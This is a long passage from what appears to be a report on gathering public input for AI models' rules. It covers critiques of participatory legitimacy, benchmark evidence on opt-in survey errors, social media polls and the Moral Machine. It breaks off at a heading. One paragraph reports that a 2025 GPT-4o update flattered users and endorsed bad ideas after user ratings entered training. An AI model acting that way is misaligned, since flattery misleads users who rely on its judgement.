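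Landemore makes this case more carefully than most. She says a small team inside Anthropic wrote Claude's 2026 constitution with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. She wants AI companies to begin instead with a worldwide consultation in which chatbots interview users. She concedes that a document based on input from a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have "limited legitimacy", but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the documents. In her plan, live online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would revise the first draft as time allowed.

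The historical comparison is less reassuring than Landemore suggests. American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional guarantee of the vote, and they got it because the Constitution could be amended and they campaigned for decades. Outsiders have no comparable way to force a change to a company's rulebook. Landemore's plan therefore depends on companies carrying out the later stages, and her own experience is discouraging. She advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme in 2023 and writes that it never came close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support.

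A thousand volunteers from across a country probably resemble its public more than one company's staff do, at least on most questions, though nobody seems to have measured this for rules about chatbots. Even a sample that is much closer to the public than the staff are can still be wrong about what the majority thinks.

Companies could also pay for a random sample or leave some decisions to elected governments. Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, considers elected governments a much better guide to the democratic will than something like a focus group, but adds that even American democracy couldn't represent the people affected in other countries. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech would be an obstacle to regulating the contents of AI constitutions. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set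 The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) responds to the argument that someone has to decide and Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. He says this confuses transparency with legitimacy, since publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He objects that Anthropic showed in 2023 that public input was feasible, then wrote its new constitution without mentioning the experiment. As evidence that the public would choose differently, he notes that the two earlier sets of principles overlapped by only about half. Abiri describes the 1,000 participants as a representative sample and their principles as "democratically formed", and his evidence about what the public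 would choose depends on that description being accurate.

### Participation as a source of approval

Other critics worry that consultation mainly serves to make a company's decisions look approved. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn against this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as when a company trains a model on people's data without consent or payment; participation as consultation, such as a one-off focus group; and participation as justice, a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build the system.

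The pattern is older than chatbots. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe how large American companies brought users into the design of office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The users got better products but were very unlikely to gain any power. Gabriel co-wrote the paper, so he evidently doesn't think that inviting people to take part is enough to make a procedure fair. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that American public agencies have similarly become good at recording what communities say about AI without letting it constrain them. People who join after others have fixed the objectives and the data can also change little of importance, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026).

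In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, ranked forms of participation on a "ladder" by how much power they give citizens. Consultation that doesn't oblige anyone to act belongs to the middle rungs, which she called tokenism. OpenAI's project fits there because staff could adopt or set aside participants' preferences. OpenAI also says a key goal of the work was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models, which makes the critics suspicious.

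There are reasonable replies. Beltoft and colleagues write that asking for input without promising to act on it is not illegitimate in itself, as long as organisers tell participants how much power they have. OpenAI was open about this, published its data and acknowledged that it had rejected some proposals. A company may also have good reason to keep a veto, because participants who see one conversation at a time can't judge every risk. If Abiri is right that Anthropic's new constitution never mentions the company's 2023 project, Anthropic at least did not use the participants' approval to justify that document.

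Better sampling would not answer the critics, because a company can ignore a random sample as easily as it can ignore volunteers. If the company adopts only the convenient findings, a random sample makes the endorsement more convincing. How participants are chosen matters more when they have more power. If their decisions were binding, a thousand volunteers from survey panels would be making rules for everyone else.

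### What organisers can claim on this view

This view fully supports only the most modest claim that organisers make for their participants, which is that they supplied ideas the developer lacked. It gives no support to the claim that their answers measure what the public thinks, and anyone who defends a project by saying it was never a poll should stop quoting its percentages as facts about "people". It supports the claim of broad agreement only if that means agreement among the participants. Fair voting and careful discussion can show that 1,000 people agree and have thought about it, but not that the people who didn't take part would agree.

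An organiser who wants both the ideas and the percentages can get them from different people. Fishkin describes one such method in his McKinsey article. A random sample deliberates first, then anyone in the population can comment online on the options and the results, and the sample's members rate the comments. Organised groups can post as much as they like, but they don't control the ratings. For a chatbot's rules, volunteers could propose the principles and a few hundred people chosen by lot could vote on them.

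## How far opt-in panels miss, and on which questions

An organiser who wants to quote percentages from a volunteer sample needs to know roughly how wrong those percentages are likely to be. Researchers estimate the error with benchmark studies, in which they ask a sample about things that official records or large government surveys have already measured, such as how many adults smoke or receive food stamps. These studies find fairly similar errors on factual questions, but it is much harder to say what those errors imply for questions about opinions.

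### Pew's comparison of six samples

Pew Research Center published the most detailed American test of opt-in samples in 2023. In June and July 2021 it had put the same questions to 29,937 adults, about 5,000 in each of six samples. Three samples came from panels that recruit by writing to random addresses, including Pew's own. The other three consisted of volunteers, one from a survey marketplace, one from a single opt-in panel and one from both kinds of source. The vendors set quotas for the volunteers by age, gender, race, ethnicity and education. Pew then weighted all six samples the same way, on politics and religion as well as demographics. The AI projects adjusted for far fewer characteristics, so a sample like theirs would probably have done no better than Pew's volunteer samples.

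Pew gave each sample a score on each of 28 benchmarks, then averaged the scores into a single figure for the sample. In the first opt-in sample, for example, 20% of respondents said they smoked every day, against 9.2% in the government's health survey, an error of 10.8 points. The errors for occasional smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked 100 cigarettes were 3.9, 3.9 and 9.7 points. The sample's score for smoking is the average size of these four errors, 7.1 points.

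The three opt-in samples had average errors of 6.4, 6.1 and 5.0 points, or 5.8 overall. The random panels had 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5, or 2.6 overall. Chance explains little of either figure, because a random sample of 5,000 has a margin of error of at most 1.4 points. The size of the errors varied greatly from one question to another, as these 12 benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Average error, random panels (points) | Average error, opt-in samples (points) |
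|---|---|---|
| Household received food stamps in 2020 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| Received Social Security in 2020 | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| Work affected by COVID-19 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| Had a job at any time in 2020 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Received workers' compensation in 2020 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Smoking | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Health insurance | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Marital status | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Turnout in the 2020 election | 8.2 | 1.3 |
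| Candidate chosen in the 2020 election | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| US citizenship | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The opt-in samples were more accurate than the random panels on only three of the 28 benchmarks (vaccination, turnout and citizenship) and tied on a fourth, the choice of candidate. The four questions about government benefits produced some of the largest errors, but without them the opt-in samples' average error is still 4.7 points, about twice the random panels' 2.3.

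Pew blames much of the error on people who answer yes to everything. That fits the benefit questions, but the opt-in samples contained too few people with jobs. The job questions had yes-or-no answers too, so people who always answer yes would have pushed the share with jobs up. The samples also overstated the share of people living in households with only one adult by about 10 points. Some of the error must therefore have another cause. The obvious candidate is that people with no job and no other adult at home have more time for surveys.

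The benchmarks aren't perfect either. The figure for food allergies came from a 2010 survey, and all six samples exceeded it, so allergies may have become more common by 2021. All six also found more people on food stamps than the government's survey did, so the official figure may be too low. But errors in a benchmark affect both kinds of sample and can't explain why the opt-in samples were usually further from it.

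Averaging errors across answer options can make a survey look more accurate than it is. Pew's score for the 2020 vote averages the errors for five options, including two candidates who each received about 1% of the vote or less. The first opt-in sample scored 1.5, but it understated Donald Trump's share by 3.8 points and overstated Joe Biden's by 1.4. That put Biden about 10 points ahead, when he had won by 4. One of the random panels missed the lead by just as much. Questions with many answer options will tend to have a low average error for the same reason, even if the survey misses badly on the option that matters.

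The three random panels had cumulative response rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7%, and the panel with the lowest rate had the smallest average error. Three panels can't establish a pattern, but a rate of 1.4% evidently didn't prevent good results, which is some evidence against the argument that low response rates have made random samples no better than volunteers. All three panels did, however, overstate turnout by 8 or 9 points and the share of fully vaccinated adults by 5 to 9, probably because people who answer letters from pollsters are also more likely to vote and get vaccinated.

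### Young and Hispanic respondents

For 25 of the benchmarks, Pew could also check the answers of particular groups. The opt-in samples' average error on these was 6.4 points for all adults. It was 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29, 10.8 for Hispanic adults, 7.2 for Black adults, 5.8 for white adults and 2.6 for people aged 65 and over, which was nearly as good as the random panels. The error varied little by education. The random panels also did worse with groups that are hard to survey, but their average errors for young, Hispanic and Black adults were all below 4 points.

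On some questions, the opt-in results for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults were too inaccurate to use. The samples overstated the share of under-30s who had received workers' compensation by 23 percentage points, though the true figure for all adults is under 1%. They overstated the share who had received food stamps by 24 points for under-30s and 25 points for Hispanic adults. Pew thinks that people who give false answers also tend to give a false age or ethnicity, so these errors are weak evidence about the honesty of people who really are young or Hispanic.

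These errors matter when reporting what different groups think about AI. A public-input project with 1,000 participants might include 200 people under 30. If those 200 were a random sample, their results would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Selection bias and false answers add further error. Weighting by age doesn't help if some of the "young" respondents aren't young, because it may give their answers more influence.

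### Differences between vendors

Opt-in samples also vary a good deal in accuracy. *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), an earlier Pew study, compared nine samples bought from eight vendors with 20 benchmarks. The average error ranged from 5.8 points for the best sample to 10.1 for the worst. Across the nine samples, it averaged 15.1 points for Hispanic adults and 11.3 for Black adults.

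A buyer could not have picked the most accurate sample from its demographics. Before weighting, the two least accurate samples were among the closest to the population demographically. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that it does little good to have the right number of Hispanic respondents if they differ from Hispanic people in general. This weakens the claims of projects that call a sample representative because it matches the census on age, gender and a few other characteristics.

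Sample design did seem to matter. Vendors tended to balance the less accurate samples only by gender, age and region, while for the better ones they also took account of education and income and spent longer collecting answers. The vendor of the best sample also adjusted for party, ideology, political interest, voter registration and internet use. Two of those variables were among the 20 benchmarks, which made the comparison partly unfair to the other samples, but the sample still came first when Kennedy and colleagues left those two out, and when they replaced the vendor's weights with their own. With only nine samples, they could not separate the effects of these features.

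That sample also outperformed Pew's random panel on nearly every measure. The random panel was the most accurate of all on topics unrelated to civic life, with an average error of 4.1 points, but its error on civic engagement was 13.4 points, as bad as the worst opt-in samples. Pew had recruited its members at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics, which must have put off people uninterested in politics. Pew later began recruiting by post and weighting for volunteering, and the 2023 study was partly a test of those changes.

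The variation between vendors is itself a problem for anyone choosing one. In *Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys*, Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues found that the volunteer samples in American surveys from 2004 were less accurate than the random ones, and that their accuracy varied much more. A buyer might get a good sample, but has no official answer to check it against.

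MacInnis and Krosnick, whose 2012 comparison also favoured random samples, used a measure that gives more weight to the worst errors. They squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root:

root mean squared error = √(Σ e² ÷ k)

Here e is the error on one question and k is the number of questions. Suppose one survey misses by 5 points on each of four questions, and another misses by 1 point on three of them and by 17 on the fourth. Both have an average absolute error of 5 points, but the root mean squared error is 5 for the first and 8.5 for the second. The second survey is more dangerous for a developer who plans to base a rule on each answer, because the data don't show which answer is 17 points off. The six opt-in samples in this study had about 1,000 respondents each, close to the size of a typical public-input project.

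Evidence from other countries is mostly similar. Surveys in Germany and India missed official vaccination figures by wide margins, though the Indian surveys were not a simple test of opt-in panels. MacInnis and Krosnick also cite a 2014 study by Erens and colleagues, who found that British volunteer panels were less accurate than a random survey on sexual behaviour and attitudes. That study is unusual in covering attitudes.

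### From facts to opinions

A large error on a fact need not produce a large error on an opinion. In Pew's 2023 study, about 27% of the volunteers reported food stamps in their household, against an official 11%. Suppose that 60% of people in such households want chatbots to give legal advice, compared with 50% of everyone else. If the extra respondents were genuine, and typical of people on food stamps, they would raise support in the sample by

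16 points × (60% − 50%) = 1.6 points

The factual error has shrunk by a factor of ten, because food stamps are only weakly related to the opinion. Conversely, a sample could match the public on food stamps, smoking and marriage and still contain too many people who like chatbots.

Pew's random panel in the 2016 study is an example of the first case. When Kennedy and colleagues reweighted the panel to remove its surplus of civic-minded people, its estimates of voting, party, ideology and news habits hardly changed. They warned that an average error of 8 points on the benchmarks does not mean an error of 8 points on, say, views about immigration.

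Their nine opt-in samples all found more Democrats than Republicans, and all found the two parties far apart on what government should do. But the share of Republicans who thought government was doing too much was 64% in one sample and 82% in another, so at least one sample missed the true figure by 9 points or more. Goel and colleagues found gaps of similar size, 7 to 9 points, between volunteers and random samples, but differences in wording and date accounted for some of that.

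The cleanest way to remove the effect of wording is to ask both kinds of sample exactly the same question at nearly the same time.

### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023 *The Economist* published a YouGov poll of opt-in panel members in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." The following month, Pew Research Center put that question and four others from the poll, word for word, to 5,140 members of its own randomly recruited panel. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3% of under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group.

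The two surveys also gave different results on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of under-30s said it should always be illegal or should be legal only in special circumstances, such as to save the mother's life. In Pew's survey, 23% said so. Pew had good reason to trust its own figure, because three other random surveys from 2023, including one of its own, found that 26% to 28% of young adults opposed abortion, though the questions were worded differently.

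Chance can't explain gaps of 17 and 25 points. Even if the opt-in poll had only 200 respondents under 30, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points on the first question and 7 on the second. Pew suspects that people who clicked through the survey for the reward had claimed to be young. If 18% of the supposed under-30s had agreed with the Holocaust statement regardless of what they believed, that would be enough to raise agreement from 3% to 20%. But the same 18% could have raised opposition to abortion from 23% to only about 37%. Either more respondents than that answered carelessly, or the genuine young volunteers also differed from other young adults.

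The political scientist John Sides, who uses YouGov's surveys in his own research, thought people were drawing too broad a conclusion. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024), he pointed out that YouGov is one of the better opt-in pollsters and that opt-in polls had been more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election. He recommended caution about individual findings, especially those about a small group and a controversial subject.

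Sides is right that the comparison can't give a typical error for opinion questions. Pew Research Center chose this poll because its results looked wrong and combined a rare attitude with an age group that had caused trouble before. Pew also thinks the question was poor, since some people agree with any statement they are unsure about, and "is a myth" is ambiguous. But its own survey used the same wording and found only 3%. So the case shows that an opt-in panel with a good reputation can be very wrong about a moral question. The problem also isn't confined to fringe beliefs, because millions of Americans oppose abortion.

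### The British churchgoing survey

A larger case followed in Britain in April 2025, when the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on two large YouGov polls of England and Wales. According to NatCen's *Is there a religious revival in Britain?*, the polls showed that the share of adults who called themselves Christian and went to church at least once a month had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Among people aged 18 to 24, it had risen from 4% to 16%.

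Some people doubted the report from the start. Tim Wyatt, a journalist who writes about religion, told CNN that the result was "such an extraordinary outlier" that it immediately made him suspicious. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, noted that the large denominations' own figures showed attendance still below pre-pandemic levels.

Random surveys also found declines. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (January 2026) used the British Social Attitudes survey, an annual study by the research organisation NatCen that draws addresses at random. Churchgoing fell from 12% of adults in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among people aged 18 to 34. The definition of churchgoing was nearly the same as the Bible Society's, but the figures covered Scotland as well as England and Wales. The government's Labour Force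 Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, measures religious identity rather than church attendance. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds in it who identify as Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

The opt-in figure for all adults was 4 points below the random one in 2018 and 3 points above it in 2024. Both errors are smaller than the 5.8-point average in Pew's American study, and either poll would have looked respectable on its own. But because the errors went in opposite directions, the two opt-in polls together showed a revival where the random ones showed a decline. Reinhart and Tibshirani had defended the Facebook vaccine survey on the grounds that a steady bias does little harm when measuring change, but the bias in these polls wasn't steady.

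The random survey also has a weakness, because in 2020 NatCen switched from interviewing people at home to surveying most of them online. People may be more willing to admit to a computer that they don't go to church, so some of the decline since 2018 could be due to the new method. But the switch can't hide a revival among the young after 2020. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that between 3% and 5% of under-35s attended a Christian service weekly in every year from 2017 to 2025.

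The Bible Society withdrew its Quiet Revival report on 26 March 2026. According to Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’ survey* (2026), the society called the survey sample "faulty" and said it could no longer regard the poll as a reliable source. YouGov took full responsibility and apologised. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov said it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly in 2024. A new analysis had found enough fraudulent respondents "to make a few points difference to the key result". YouGov could not work out the full effect because some of its newer checks can't be applied to old data, and it promised to run the survey again.

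YouGov's quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity were part of the problem. They were meant to improve the sample, since young people from ethnic minorities are especially likely to attend new evangelical churches. Rivers recommends combining characteristics in this way for weighting. But a panel has few genuine members in some of these combinations, and YouGov says that fraudsters target such groups because they expect to receive more surveys and more rewards. Finer quotas may therefore make a survey depend more on people whose stated age and ethnicity nobody has checked.

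The Bible Society could not have found the fault by itself. It asked YouGov about the method but had no access to the company's fraud-detection tools, and YouGov's researchers found nothing wrong when they rechecked the data after the first press reports. An AI developer that buys a sample is in a similar position. It might not get the outside scrutiny that the Bible Society did, because no long-running random survey asks how chatbots should behave the way British Social Attitudes asks about church.

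The society still maintains that its report's main message was largely true. It cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 went to a service at least monthly, compared with 34% of older ones. NatCen replied that the gap in its own surveys averages about six points and existed before the pandemic. So young Christians may well be more observant than older ones, but there are fewer of them.

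YouGov's panel also supplied the respondents for the Anthropic Public Record in late 2025. The fault in the British survey is not evidence of a fault in that one, and YouGov says it has since greatly strengthened its checks. But Anthropic's margin of error of ±0.6 points for its national figures would not cover selection bias or fraud, the two kinds of error seen in Britain. Any results for small groups deserve more caution than the national ones.

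### Testing opinions about AI

Opinions about religion and abortion may be poor guides to opinions about chatbots. People have usually held their views on abortion for years, but many have never thought about whether an AI model should give moral advice unasked. They might answer such a question almost at random, or choose whatever sounds polite. Either could lead volunteers and randomly chosen people to give similar answers, even if the two groups would disagree after some thought.

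To test how far opt-in samples miss on questions about AI, researchers would need to put identical questions to an opt-in sample and a random panel in the same weeks. Comparing published polls wouldn't be enough, because small differences in wording and date can change the results. The Anthropic project's 275 moderated statements would suit this test. The organisers put them to only one sample, made up entirely of volunteers, so we can't tell from the votes how a random sample would have answered.

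Such a test need not be expensive. Putting 21 of the statements to NORC's random panel would cost about $21,000 at its 2023 starting price of $3,000 for three questions. The organisers could choose some statements that nearly everyone supported, some that divided the participants and some that only a few people liked. They would then learn roughly how large the errors are and whether their size depends on the kind of statement.

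### Choosing questions for an opt-in panel

Until somebody runs that test, organisers can at least choose questions that opt-in panels have handled well, such as how items rank in popularity. Kennedy and colleagues asked about 11 personal interests, from gardening to hip-hop, and the most popular ones tended to be the same in all the samples even when the percentages differed. An opt-in panel may well give a useful answer about which five of 50 proposed principles people like most. It is less likely to show reliably whether the fifth has 48% support or 55%.

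Opt-in panels also do well when the answer is closely tied to something the pollster can adjust for. The 2020 vote was among the most accurate items in Pew's study, and Pew had weighted every sample by party. Weighting by party should also help with AI questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, provided the organisers record party. It will help much less with a question such as whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, if the answer depends more on temperament than on party.

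Opt-in panels measure rare opinions poorly. An error of 5 points barely matters when 80% of people support a rule, but it can double the apparent support for something that 5% of people want. A developer could easily conclude that a substantial minority wants a chatbot to help with something most people find repellent, when few of those respondents are real people who meant their answers.

Opt-in samples can also misestimate differences between groups, and larger samples don't solve this. In the 2016 study, they rarely gave accurate estimates of how being Black or Hispanic affected an outcome after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. A project that uses an opt-in sample to report what Hispanic Americans want from AI could therefore be wrong both about what they want and about how it differs from what other people want. Judging by Pew's 2023 figures, results for people over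 65 are probably more accurate, although volunteers of that age may be unusually comfortable with computers.

The form of the question also matters. Participants in the Anthropic project voted to agree, disagree or pass on each statement, much as respondents did with the statement about the Holocaust. Careless participants who agree with everything raise support for every statement. OpenAI asked its participants to rank four responses, which prevents this. Careless participants can still rank at random, but random rankings tend to cancel out.

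## How far social media polls and viral websites miss

A company that buys an opt-in sample can see each respondent's stated age and sex and turn people away once a quota is full, but someone who posts a question on X (formerly Twitter) can do neither. Most of the people who see the question follow the account that posted it or one that shared it, and the platform's software determines who else sees it. A viral website attracts visitors in much the same way, although its operators can ask them about themselves.

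### Election polls on Twitter and X

Elections are the best test of social media polls because the polls can be compared with official vote counts. *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,753 polls posted before the 2016 and 2020 elections. In 2020, Donald Trump received 60% in the median poll but only about 48% of the two-party vote. In 2016, the figures were 59% and 49%. Some polls asked who would win, not whom people supported, so the gap is not entirely an error in measuring voting intentions. Still, the first of Pew's opt-in samples missed Trump's 2020 share by only 3.8 points.

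The polls with the most votes were the least accurate. About 70% of the polls got fewer than 100 votes. The most popular 15% got 92% of all poll votes in 2020, and their median share for Trump was 86%, an error of about 38 points. This is probably because polls gain votes when people share them, and the people who shared or liked these polls leaned further to the right than those who wrote them.

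The polls also disagreed with one another far more than conventional polls did. In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) found a variance of 750 among Twitter polls on the 2020 race, against 10 among conventional polls. These correspond to standard deviations of about 27 and 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points among polls with 50 votes each. Much of the remaining variation presumably depends on whose followers answered.

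Twitter did not disclose who voted, so the researchers treated users who retweeted or liked each poll as likely voters. Software estimated their age and sex from names and photos, and their politics from the accounts they followed. These users resembled the public fairly well in age and sex but were much more Republican. Yet in Pew figures the researchers also cite, social media users were more Democratic than the public (36% versus 30%). Even an accurate profile of a platform's users can therefore poorly predict who will answer a particular question there.

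In 2024 a poll by Elon Musk, the owner of X, attracted more than 5 million votes, 73% of them for Trump. Trump won about 51% of the two-candidate vote in the election, so the poll overstated his support by about 22 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of five people. Grabowicz (2024) reports in *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections* that Trump publicised several such polls on his own platform, Truth Social. These polls may well have misled people. Yang, Son and colleagues found that biased polls on X make the favoured candidate seem more popular and reduce trust in polling, and that fact-checking notes did little to correct this.

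### Bought votes and bots

Anyone can buy votes in a Twitter poll. Scarano and colleagues ran nine test polls. For each, they bought 100 votes from one of five online shops and added one genuine vote. The sellers delivered extra, so the public totals ranged from 120 to 138. But Twitter also showed each poll's author a private count, which was one in every case. Twitter may have recognised the bought votes as fake and displayed them to the public anyway.

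The researchers used the gap between the public and private vote counts to look for bought votes in real polls. They asked 984 people who had posted election polls in 2020 for their private totals, but only 22 replied. Those 22 polls had 3,605 votes in public and 1,555 in private, which makes 57% of the votes questionable. However, when the researchers asked university colleagues to vote in another test poll and bought no votes, 33 of the 82 votes were also missing from the private count.

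If Twitter always left out 40% of genuine votes, as in that test, the 1,555 private votes would imply about 2,590 genuine ones, and about 28% of the public total would still look fake. This rough estimate comes from a few polls whose creators chose to reply. The share of questionable votes was also higher before election day than after it, when vote buyers had less to gain. Together these findings suggest manipulation but don't prove it.

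Scarano and colleagues also looked for bots in their study of 1,753 polls. Software classified 17% of the accounts that retweeted the polls as likely bots, compared with 4% of the accounts that wrote them. But they found no clear relation between the share of bots among a poll's likely voters and its result. The share of Republicans mattered far more. In their model of the 2020 polls, replacing an audience of moderates with one of Republicans would raise Trump's share by 42 points. Removing the bots would probably have left most of the bias in place, although bought votes could come from accounts that don't retweet.

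### How far correction closed the gap

The group also tried poststratification, which had worked well on the Xbox poll. For 2016 and 2020, it reduced the errors to as little as 1 or 2 points. In 2024, polls on X gave Trump an average of 70% to 75%, and the corrected figure hovered around 50%, according to UMass Amherst's *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated* (2024), published on election day. Trump won 49.8% to 48.3%.

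The correction clearly removed most of a bias of more than 20 points, but it is harder to say whether the result was better than a sensible guess. A guess of an even split between the two main parties would have been off by no more than 4 points in every presidential election since 2000. The corrected figures also moved roughly in step with betting markets and a well-known forecast in October, but UMass Amherst acknowledges that this compares a share of the vote with a chance of winning.

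Correcting a social media poll is harder than correcting a panel because researchers have to guess who answered. They used software to label accounts by characteristic, and a human checker who could see the software's answer first agreed with it for 88% to 93% of a sample of accounts, depending on the characteristic. The researchers also had to assume that people who share a poll resemble those who vote in it without sharing. Making these corrections became difficult in 2023, when Twitter closed the service through which academics had obtained its data. Twitter, now called X, could correct its polls much better because it has far more data on its users.

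Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, took another approach to the 2020 election. They sampled accounts that had recently posted about the candidates and used a language model to infer each user's characteristics and voting behaviour from their posts. They then applied MRP, adding a term to correct for the severe bias of online samples. The language model's labels tended to agree with those of human raters.

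People's posts and the accounts they follow can reveal which party they support, but are much weaker evidence of whether they want a chatbot to refuse medical questions.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to ask the public online how machines should behave was the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they launched it in June 2016 only as a companion survey to a paper, and that it crashed 30 minutes later. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.6 million decisions the site eventually collected from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

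Visitors saw 13 accidents per session. In each, the visitor chose which of two groups a car would kill. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. Being young instead of old raised that chance by 49 percentage points. Visitors also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

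The website's size made this design possible. A survey of 1,000 people could test two or three such factors, but not nine in each of 130 countries. However, the visitors had all selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues thought they probably resembled the tech-savvy, internet-connected population interested in driverless cars.

The researchers checked the results in several ways. Among the about 493,000 visitors who answered optional questions about themselves, no preference changed direction between men and women, rich and poor, or religious and less religious people. The researchers also ran a poststratification analysis and considered the results a good sign. Countries grouped together roughly as they do in surveys of cultural values, and those culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Even so, the researchers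 advised policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would not reveal a bias that all the countries' samples share, such as having too many young technology enthusiasts.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the findings on a better sample. They recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. About half had to choose which group a car should kill, as on the website, and their answers closely matched those given there. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and on most questions they did. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

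The quotas made little difference, but adding one answer option reversed several conclusions. Prolific's members are volunteers too, so the study can't show how a random sample would have answered. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* can't show this either, despite its 70,000 participants, because they were visitors to the Moral Machine website.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the equal-treatment option was the only one without the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray reworded that option, support for it fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, although large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status. Awad and colleagues also reported answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Most slider answers agreed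 with the original findings, including the preference for saving the young. On social status, however, people favoured the rich in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, so the sliders are not a neutral test. The two sides still disagree about age, and about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted people of different ages treated equally. Differences between the samples probably don't explain the disagreement, because both samples answered similarly when forced to choose.

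Before the Moral Machine team published its main results, some of its members helped turn the website's votes into a decision procedure. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors. The method estimates how much weight each voter gives to each factor, averages the weights, and selects the option with the highest score. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) argues that this averaging gives minorities less than their share of influence. Suppose 30% of voters have priorities unrelated to those of the other 70%, and both groups hold theirs equally strongly. By a geometric calculation, the averaged weights would favour the minority in only about 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree. On a viral website, this could affect even a group that makes up half the population, because it would be a minority of the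 voters if its members rarely visited.

### Open votes and feedback at AI companies

AI companies also collect open votes, often on single responses, as when ChatGPT users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding these ratings to the signals used in training. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the changes had weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. A random sample of users might also have enjoyed the flattery, so self-selection was probably not the main problem.

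Open feedback also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, but users soon posted examples of absurd praise on social media, where Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged the problem. A screenshot of a model praising a terrible plan, like a bug report, is useful whoever posts it.

Company leaders have also put questions to their followers. Scarano and colleagues note that Musk used Twitter polls for business decisions, including one about replacing himself as Twitter's chief executive. In June 2025 he asked X users to reply with "divisive facts", meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true, for training Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. The request was very likely to attract people with particular opinions, and the post did not explain how xAI would choose among the replies.

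In February 2025, Altman polled X users on whether OpenAI's next open model should be a small reasoning model or one that could run on a phone. The reasoning model won narrowly. OpenAI released two open reasoning models that August, but this doesn't show that the poll decided the choice. He was also asking about the type of product, not its behaviour. For the first draft of the Model Spec in 2024, OpenAI instead invited comments through an online form. Comments are more useful than votes for writing rules because staff can judge the reasons people give, even if they don't know how many others agree.

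Social media can also reach people ordinary surveys miss. Scarano and colleagues suggest that people who distrust pollsters may be happy to answer a poll from someone who shares their politics. Such people could raise useful objections that an AI developer would not hear from a paid panel.

The number of complaints is much less informative. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested online, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The protests were good evidence that some people cared a great deal, but not good evidence of how many did. A developer can find that out more easily than most pollsters, because it has a list of its account holders and can ask a random sample of them.

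## Whether the respondents are real and sincere

Nobody paid visitors to the Moral Machine, so they had little reason to answer dishonestly. Opt-in panels reward members for each survey they finish, whether or not their answers are true, and some members make no effort to tell the truth. Survey researchers call these people bogus respondents. Quotas and weighting don't remove them, because both rely on what people say about themselves.

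### Why paid surveys attract false answers

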